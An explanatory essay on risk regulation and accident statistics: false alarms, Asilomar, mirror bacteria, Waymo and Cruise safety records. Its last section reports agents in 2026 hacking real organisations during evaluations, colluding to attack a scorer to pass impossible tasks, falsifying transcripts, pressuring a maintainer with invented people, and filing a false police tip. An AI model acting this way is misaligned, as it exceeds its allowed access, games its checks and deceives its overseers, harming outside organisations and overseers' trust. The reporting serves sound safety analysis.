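To fill this gap, the second volume included *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for which Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that someone had called a false alarm. They accepted only four of the 88 cases they found as real false alarms. Their study built on an earlier analysis, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

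| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power in the United States |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

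The agency concluded in publicity carried by PreventionWeb that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". The review doesn't support this, largely because of how it defines a false alarm. A case counts as one only if regulators acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

This sets a high standard for showing that a suspected risk was harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Cases that don't meet the standard go into the uncertain category, which is the largest. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict, four were false alarms, or about 13%. If half of the uncertain cases also turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 20 out of 64, or 31%.

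Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the original study required too little evidence to call a risk real. In his view, the study counted some risks as real because regulators had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or because a statistical association might have been causal. Such criteria can classify a risk as real even if it doesn't exist.

The definition also leaves out restrictions that were too strict for a small but real danger, although critics of precaution complain about those too. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, but that doesn't tell us whether the controls were worth their cost. Similarly, Germany's nuclear phase-out could hardly count as a false alarm, however many people died from the smoke of coal burned in place of nuclear power, because reactors do sometimes melt down.

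Excluding alarms that did not lead to regulation is more reasonable than it looks. A writer for Cambridge Network attacked the agency over the MMR vaccine, because children had caught dangerous diseases after their parents became afraid of it. Hansen and Tickner agree that the evidence shows no link between the vaccine and autism. But they left the case out because no government restricted the vaccine, so the case is evidence of the harm a scare can do, not of harm from regulation.

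Hansen and Tickner admit that their sorting is partly subjective, but they published the full list so that others could repeat it. Their selection method should also have favoured finding false alarms, since most of the cases came from a few books and articles by people who complained about false alarms. Even so, many of these complaints were about dangers that had not been disproved.

The four accepted cases provide little evidence about restricting technologies, because two of them involved no restriction. In one, American officials planted more corn because they feared that a plant disease would again destroy much of the harvest. In the other, they tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976, after an outbreak among 12 soldiers. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," President Ford said. Precaution can therefore be a reason to use a technology quickly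 as well as to restrict one. One adviser proposed making the vaccine but storing it until a pandemic looked more likely, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long. The pandemic never came, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, which affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

In 1977, the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism probably doesn't apply to people. The label was therefore a mistake, though a reasonable one given the evidence at the time. The restriction was also mild, since people could still buy saccharin.

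Food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, is the only case that resembles the restrictions people fear for AI. American regulators allowed it for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. Hansen and Tickner say this had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could achieve the same result. Their argument would be more convincing if producers had achieved it. Their paper cites estimates that food-borne disease cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, and that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs. The case also lasted well over a decade, which counts against their suggestion that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly.

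The nitrites case is a better model for regulators. These preservatives prevent botulism, a deadly food poisoning, but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 American regulators kept nitrites legal but lowered the permitted amount in bacon and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Average nitrite residues in cured meat later fell to a fifth of their former level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

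### Asilomar and mirror-image bacteria

Regulators changed their minds about irradiation when it was already on the market. Biologists have twice tried to restrict their own work at a much earlier stage, before it had harmed anyone.

In 1974 several leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous new microbes. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards that matched the estimated risk, including, for some experiments, the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the danger was smaller than feared. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

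The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research did little harm because it was short, it covered a narrow class of experiments, and scientists used the time to decide the conditions for ending it. It is harder to say whether the pause prevented any harm. James Watson, who had signed the call for it, later dismissed the fears as groundless. No disaster occurred, but that could be because he was right or because the safeguards worked.

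An article in Homeland Security Newswire cites Asilomar as a precedent for slowing AI, but warns that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may. In 1974 most of the relevant work took place in laboratories that depended on public grants, so governments could enforce the rules by withholding money. AI companies raise their own money, which is one reason their voluntary pauses are harder to rely on.

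The current case concerns *mirror-image bacteria*, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade immune systems and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away, and proposed that nobody try unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

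Mirror organisms are close to the ideal case for Gardiner's rule. The threat is credible, nobody can estimate its probability, the worst outcome is intolerable, and there is little to gain from making a complete mirror organism. Restricting them would not take away any existing product or treatment. The main known benefit is mirror-image medicines, which the body breaks down more slowly, and chemists can make simple ones without a living cell.

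It is harder to decide how close researchers should be allowed to get to creating a living mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to build proteins, would make those medicines easier to produce, but it would also be a step towards a mirror bacterium. Someone who supports banning the bacterium may still think that banning the ribosome goes too far. Some people think the useful and dangerous parts of general-purpose AI can't be separated in this way, because they expect both to come from the same planning ability.

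If a restriction on mirror bacteria works, nobody will learn whether it was necessary. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they can't safely release a mirror bacterium to find out.

### Why the record gives no error rate

Historical cases can understate how often regulators restrict safe technologies, because a restriction limits the evidence that could show it was unnecessary. Suppose regulators consider 100 suspect technologies, of which 20 are dangerous. They restrict 40, including 15 of the dangerous ones, and permit the other 60. They have wrongly permitted five technologies and wrongly restricted 25. The five dangerous technologies they permitted eventually harm people, so historians find all five mistakes. If later research clears only one in five of the safe technologies that regulators restricted, historians will also find five mistaken restrictions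 and miss the other 20.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a chemical slightly raises the rate of a common disease, people may never suspect it, and so never notice that permitting it was a mistake. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger.

Historians can't observe what would have happened under the other decision, but they can sometimes find a substitute. For thalidomide, they can compare the United States with West Germany. The German nuclear study used a model trained on thousands of hours of data. Asilomar has no comparable substitute because no group of similar countries carried on without safeguards.

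The historical record is also a poor guide to the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it afterward. Survivors will find no extinction in the record whether the risk over the past century was negligible or 50%. Smaller disasters are an imperfect substitute, since they teach people how to recover from disasters that leave most of society intact.

CFCs came closer to causing a global disaster than their reputation as a regulatory success suggests. They damage the ozone layer because they contain chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, pointed out in 1995 that bromine is far more destructive. He thought that if the chemical industry had happened to build its products around bromine instead, the ozone hole would have covered the whole world year-round during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

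## Accident rates and the safety people demand

Ordinary accidents are frequent enough to count, but we can't tell from past restrictions how often regulators get it wrong. To learn anything from accident counts, people have to decide what to divide them by and how low the resulting rate should be.

### Deaths per mile, per hour and per year

Accidents usually increase as people use a technology more, so analysts divide the number of accidents by some measure of use. Which of two activities looks safer can depend on the measure. In 2000 a column in the magazine F&SF put the risk at roughly one death per 100 million miles by car and one per billion miles by airliner. The table converts these figures from distance to time, assuming average speeds of 30 and 500 miles per hour.

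| | Car | Airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per billion miles | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths per million hours | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Yearly risk for a regular user | 1 in 10,000 (10,000 miles a year) | 1 in 10,000 (100,000 miles a year) |

Flying was ten times safer than driving per mile but somewhat more dangerous per hour, and a frequent flyer faced about the same yearly risk as an ordinary driver. Airlines have become much safer since then, but the choice of unit still matters. Someone travelling from Boston to Chicago should compare risks per mile or per trip, because the distance is fixed. Risk per hour is more useful for comparing ways to spend a fixed amount of time, such as a free afternoon.

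Deaths per person per year are useful to a health official dividing a budget, but they make rare activities look safe. If 1,000 people in a country of 50 million climb mountains and five of them die each year, the risk is 1 in 10 million per resident and 1 in 200 per climber.

An accident rate can also be inaccurate if its incidents and miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives 1.67 incidents per million miles for self-driving cars, but it counts incidents from several places and miles only from California. Monthly incidents rose very slightly over the years while incidents per mile fell, but both trends could be due to chance.

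AI agents have no obvious equivalent of the mile for measuring accident rates. One could count their failures per task, per user or per hour of running time, but none of these units suits a failure that affects every copy at once.

### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much risk the public accepts. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* he argued that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and deaths through trial, error and correction. If so, researchers can infer from existing risks how much risk people will accept for a given benefit, a method economists call *revealed preference*.

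Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and put a dollar value on their benefits. He drew three tentative conclusions:

- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial may be eight times as dangerous.
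- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed the same data and could not reproduce the results. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as the amount miners would earn for safe work, and found that risk then rose only in proportion to the extra pay.

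For other voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising at closer to the square of the benefit than the cube. For involuntary ones, risk rose with about the sixth power, but that curve rested on three data points. The two curves also crossed, so the ratio between them was not a constant 1,000. The position of the point for electricity was doubtful too, because Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year and another reasonable method gave $100.

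The main difficulty is that accident records show what risks people put up with, and better data would not change that. By Starr's method, the asbestos dust in British factories in 1930 was an acceptable risk, although the workers knew little about it and had few other jobs to choose from.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Some rated the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and others rated the risks. Everyone then said whether each activity's current risk was acceptable, or how many times safer it should be or riskier it could be. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary, new or controllable it was.

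Respondents considered most current risks too high, and the risks they perceived were only weakly related to the benefits. This contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance. But the levels of risk they called acceptable did rise with the benefits, as he had claimed. The results of the two methods therefore differ more on whether society has reached a good balance than on what a good balance would be.

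The nine characteristics tended to fall into two groups. *Dread risk* covers dangers that seem likely to kill many people at once, are certain to be fatal and frighten people instinctively. *Unknown risk* covers dangers that are new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. This makes Starr's ratio hard to interpret even if it is right. Nuclear power is both involuntary and dreaded, and we can't tell from accident records which of the two bothers people.

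Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study online with 83 Americans. The ranking of risks had hardly changed in 35 years, but dread mattered more and now included more of people's dislike of involuntary and uncontrollable risks. Participants rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, with average scores of 64 and 50 on a scale where the least risky item scored 10. They had been asked to think about the risk of dying, and cars kill far more people than nuclear power does.

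*Risk within Reason* treats reactions like this as a flaw in how society manages risk. It argues that people pay too much attention to vivid, unlikely dangers and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little to the risks of cars and diet. The nuclear score is certainly wrong as an estimate of yearly deaths, but someone who gives it because a reactor might one day make a city uninhabitable is counting a loss that the yearly average doesn't show.

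Such surveys also have a weakness. Fischhoff's instructions said that extra safety comes at a price, but not what the price was. Respondents can ask for a technology to be ten times safer without giving anything up.

### Three official limits

Some regulators have written down an *acceptable-risk threshold*, a level of risk below which an activity may go ahead.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986. One was that, for an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. Another goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1% of the risk from other causes.

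Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses bands instead of a single line:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

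In the middle band, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The HSE's approach therefore combines a threshold with a risk-benefit comparison.

In aviation, any failure that would probably destroy a large airliner must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Engineers derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures had caused about a tenth of them. The engineers divided that tenth among an assumed 100 ways systems could fail catastrophically.

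Whose risk a safety goal limits matters as much as the numerical limit. The American goal protects an average neighbour of the plant. Econlib quotes the risk analyst John Graham complaining about pollution rules that protect an imaginary person who lives within 200 metres of a factory for 70 years and stays outdoors nearly all the time. A strict limit set to protect that person can be very expensive and save almost nobody.

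Limits on individual risk can also allow a risk of catastrophe. The hypothetical Technology B has a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's yearly risk is therefore 1 in 200,000, which falls in the HSE's tolerable band. The HSE has a separate guideline, written with chemical plants in mind, that accidents killing 50 or more people should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year at any one site. B would meet that guideline too.

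### Numbers for AI

Whether AI would meet these limits would depend largely on whose forecast one believed. The tournament experts' median forecast was a 3% risk of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year, well over the HSE's limit for the public. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is under the limit.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in 2024 that AI companies state how much risk they consider acceptable. They advised against testing each model directly against that level, because estimates of the risk are too unreliable. Instead, they recommended that companies use the level to choose *capability thresholds*, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and base their decisions mainly on those. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to set the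 acceptable level.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark wanted companies to calculate, before building a very advanced AI, the probability that people would lose control of it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, who later said he had approved the first nuclear test in 1945 because the odds of it igniting the atmosphere were slightly less than one in three million. The scientists who considered that risk could calculate from known physics, but nobody has comparable equations for the behaviour of an AI system.

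Rodriguez (2026) describes a rule based on capability. Once a model became extremely good at hacking, for instance, its developer would have to prove that it could control the model before making it more powerful. Companies already use such thresholds, but each sets its own and can change them. Rodriguez thinks an independent body should set and enforce them, but admits that today's tests may be too weak to prove that a developer can control its model.

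Some safety engineers object that AI companies don't put a number on the harm their systems might cause. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that the limits for nuclear and other dangerous systems came from decisions about how much harm society would accept, and that AI companies were replacing these standards with vaguer ones of their own. In 2026 an unnamed safety engineer, whose views appear in HeadTopics' *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論*, similarly complained that AI laboratories redefine "safety" to suit themselves, while engineers ask how many people a system might kill. The engineer also thought it inconsistent to compare AI to nuclear weapons while rejecting the methods developed to assess nuclear risks.

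The criticism is fair when a company calls its model safe without saying how safe or for what use. It applies equally to people who want a pause, and the engineer was sceptical of them for the same reason. But a missing number doesn't show that the risk is small. Nuclear engineers get their figures by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators in a plant whose purpose they know. They could do something similar for an AI program that controls one water pump. For an agent that may work on any task, nobody can list what the calculation would need to include.

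### How many miles would prove a car safe

A driverless car's safety is hard to prove, even though the car acts alone in one bounded task and people have a century of accident data to compare it with. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe.

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile and the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*.

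Suppose the driverless cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that *F* is 0.0000000109. To claim with 95% confidence that they are no worse, their makers need a distance that such cars would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate per mile is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died on the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

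It takes much longer to show that the cars are somewhat better than people. Let *H* be the human death rate and *λ* the cars' true rate. The distance needed is then about

*n* = *λ* × (1.645 / (*H* − *λ*))².

If the cars are 20% safer, the test would take 5 billion miles, or about 225 years for the same fleet, and they would still have only an even chance of passing. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

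By the same arithmetic, aircraft makers would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to prove a failure rate of one per billion hours, so they rely instead on analysing the design, testing components and adding backup systems. Kalra and Paddock conclude that car makers also need methods besides driving, and that regulators should write rules they can change as they learn more.

### Waymo's record

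By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly RAND's distance, but this does not prove that they cause fewer deaths. They have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles. RAND's death rate also covers the whole country, including motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to show a difference in fatal crashes.

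For injuries there is much more evidence. Waymo's own researchers published the newest peer-reviewed comparison, covering 56.7 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, sorted crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The company has since extended the comparison on its website:

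| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. The smallest significant reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was in rear-end crashes. This may be because many of them were human drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

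The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same places, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. It counts every vehicle in a crash, to match Waymo's figures. Across the United States, human drivers have 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's figures with the crash rate would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

Some of the other choices favour Waymo. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars and does not allow for time of day, and nobody has tested the comparison in heavy snow. An insurance study cited by Waymo partly addresses the age of the cars. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those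 for human-driven cars in general and 90% lower than those for recent models.

An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) made the comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, a gap that Streetsblog (2026) suggests may be due to inconsistent reporting. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes people would have reported, and they excluded more than three quarters of them. If they excluded too many, the study overstates how much safer Waymo is.

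Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, but its competitors don't, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the kinds of crashes driverless and human-driven cars have, but this comparison can't show how often they crash.

Other companies' cars may be far less safe than Waymo's. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. Licensing every driverless car because of Waymo's record would be a serious mistake.

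### Cruise and the school buses

Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost permission to run driverless cars in California because of one crash and what the company told officials about it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, calling the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of leaving out the dragging when it described the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

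The suspension was reasonable even if Cruise's cars crashed less often than human drivers do. One crash is almost no evidence about a crash rate, but this one revealed a fault. The car had not detected the person underneath it, and every car with the same software might have failed in the same way. The company's account of the crash also gave the regulator a reason to doubt its other safety claims.

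Federal regulators have investigated Waymo over behaviour that its crash statistics don't include. In October 2025 they opened an investigation after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin reported about 20 similar violations, several of them after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. The company recalled the software in December. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries and prompting another investigation.

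Driving past a stopped school bus rarely injures anyone, so a fleet could do it for years without raising its injury rate. Regulators who waited for injuries would be ignoring the best evidence they had. A recall of a whole fleet is quick only when the engineers understand the fault.

### How much safer than people?

Many people would not accept a driverless car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published a survey of 499 people who judged different levels of traffic risk, some for driverless cars and some for ordinary ones. They calculated from the answers that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about one hundredth of the existing risk.

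Waymo's injury-crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark, so it would meet the lower standard if injuries were the measure. A company would have to drive many billions of miles to show that it met the higher standard for deaths.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan offered one explanation for these demands in 2021. Most people think they drive better than average, so they see a self-driving car that is only a little safer than the average driver as more dangerous than driving themselves. Some of them are right, though not all of them can be. According to a figure Kalra and Paddock cite, 41% of fatal crashes involve drunk driving, so a careful driver who never drinks may well be safer driving than riding in a car that is 20% safer than average. Pedestrians can't choose who is driving, so they would still be better off with the car.

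Demanding much more safety also allows preventable harm while people wait. If self-driving cars 80% safer than human drivers could replace all American driving at once, each year spent waiting for better ones would mean about 32,000 extra deaths. The actual number is far lower, because replacing the cars would take decades. But RAND researchers who modelled gradual adoption still found that introducing slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

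In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. This is Bloom's argument about comparing a technology with its alternatives. Streetsblog calls the human standard "way too low". Both can be right, since a city that wants fewer deaths can let safer cars replace dangerous drivers and also slow traffic or run more buses.

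### Polls on the pace of AI

Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, though she does not name the poll. In an earlier Gallup survey, from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible.

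These answers are good evidence that a slowdown would be popular in principle, but they don't show how much slower people want AI to go or what they would give up for it. Like Fischhoff's participants, people who say the present situation is too risky have not had to give up anything for more safety. Pollsters could ask whether they would accept a two-year delay to a possible cancer drug, or higher prices for AI services, in return for a stated reduction in the risk.

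The answers also depend on what people think a slowdown means. Rodriguez thinks many picture ChatGPT being switched off, but companies could stop building more powerful models and leave the existing ones in use. Someone who opposes switching off ChatGPT might readily accept this kind of slowdown.

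## Tests and incidents involving AI agents

By the end of 2026, AI agents had a short accident record, which gives some idea of whether their accidents are as independent and limited as car crashes. Most of the record comes from security tests, in which a developer or government institute tells agents to break into a computer system to measure how well they can do it. In several of these tests that year, agents attacked real organisations that had no part in the test.

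### Seven hundred agents and one attack

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. It had reduced the usual safeguards, for instance by switching off the *cyber classifiers* (filters that block hacking) on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved in the permitted way.

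Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

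The attack is strong evidence against treating agents' failures as independent. Unlike drivers who crash, agents can send each other instructions for repeating a failure. When one agent found a way in, others copied it, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on their message board quickly joined. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

Nobody can use this attack to estimate the chance that an agent will attack someone, because for most purposes it was one accident with 700 participants. Those 700 were 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the message board, not of all the agents OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000 in all, 3.5% took part.

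The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The three investigators' remit did not include how far the break-in went or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Investigators will also find it harder to learn from this accident than from a car crash. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although every case they found was an obvious experiment. They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol because there was so much material, and they admitted that they could not rule out deception by the model, which had taken part in the attack.

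### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, in which its Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were looking for secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left the connection open. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products.

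The damage differed between the three cases:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure.
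- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, caused these incidents. Four of the six affected the same company. All three incidents happened in Irregular's environment, as did a fourth involving a rival developer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. A shared supplier can therefore cause correlated failures even among models from competing companies.

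### Why 10 runs in 122 is not an accident rate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in its own tests. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, asking an agent to solve a hacking challenge each time. The institute switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

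In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though some of the actions had small effects.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. One could misread this as meaning that an AI agent has about a 1 in 12 chance of attacking a stranger whenever somebody uses it. But the figure depends heavily on which models AISI happened to test, as its counts show:

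| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

Excluding Mythos 5, the rate would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The tasks were also very different from ordinary ones. AISI chose hard hacking challenges, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet. AISI's 122 runs can't be used to calculate an accident rate for deployed agents, because that would require a count of ordinary uses and the runs include none.

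To turn the 8.2% into a rate for ordinary use, one would have to know at least two more things: what share of ordinary tasks resemble the test, and how often the usual safeguards fail to stop an attack. Suppose that 1 task in 10,000 resembles the test, that safeguards miss 5% of attacks and that agents never attack anyone during other tasks. The rate is then

0.082 × 0.0001 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 2.4 million tasks.

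If instead 1 task in 100 resembles the test and safeguards miss half of the attacks, the rate is about 1 in 2,400, a thousand times higher. With 100 million tasks a day, the first estimate means 41 attacks a day and the second 41,000. We cannot determine from the test which estimate is closer to the true rate.

Anthropic's figure of 1 in 23,500 comes from tests, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use either. It is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's, but that may be due more to differences between the tests than between the models. Anthropic searched a large archive of tests, most of which probably gave the agents no open route to the internet.

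### Agents that nobody had asked to hack

A few cases suggest that agents also attack outsiders outside hacking tests, so running those tests more carefully may not solve most of the problem. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

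Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using public data to trace this and related activity for the company Asymmetric Security. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, they concluded that the agents had probably been looking for health statistics and other data, possibly as part of a test, and had turned to outside services when they could not get it. They found that agents had entered some organisations' staging sites, which developers use to try out changes, and probed many others. Because some records were erased or inaccessible, the investigators could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

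Anthropic also disclosed three such incidents in October, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). Its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form against instructions and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying.

These cases show that a research task can end in a break-in or a false report. How often this happens is unknown, because none of the cases includes the total number of tasks run.

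### Two models under three tests

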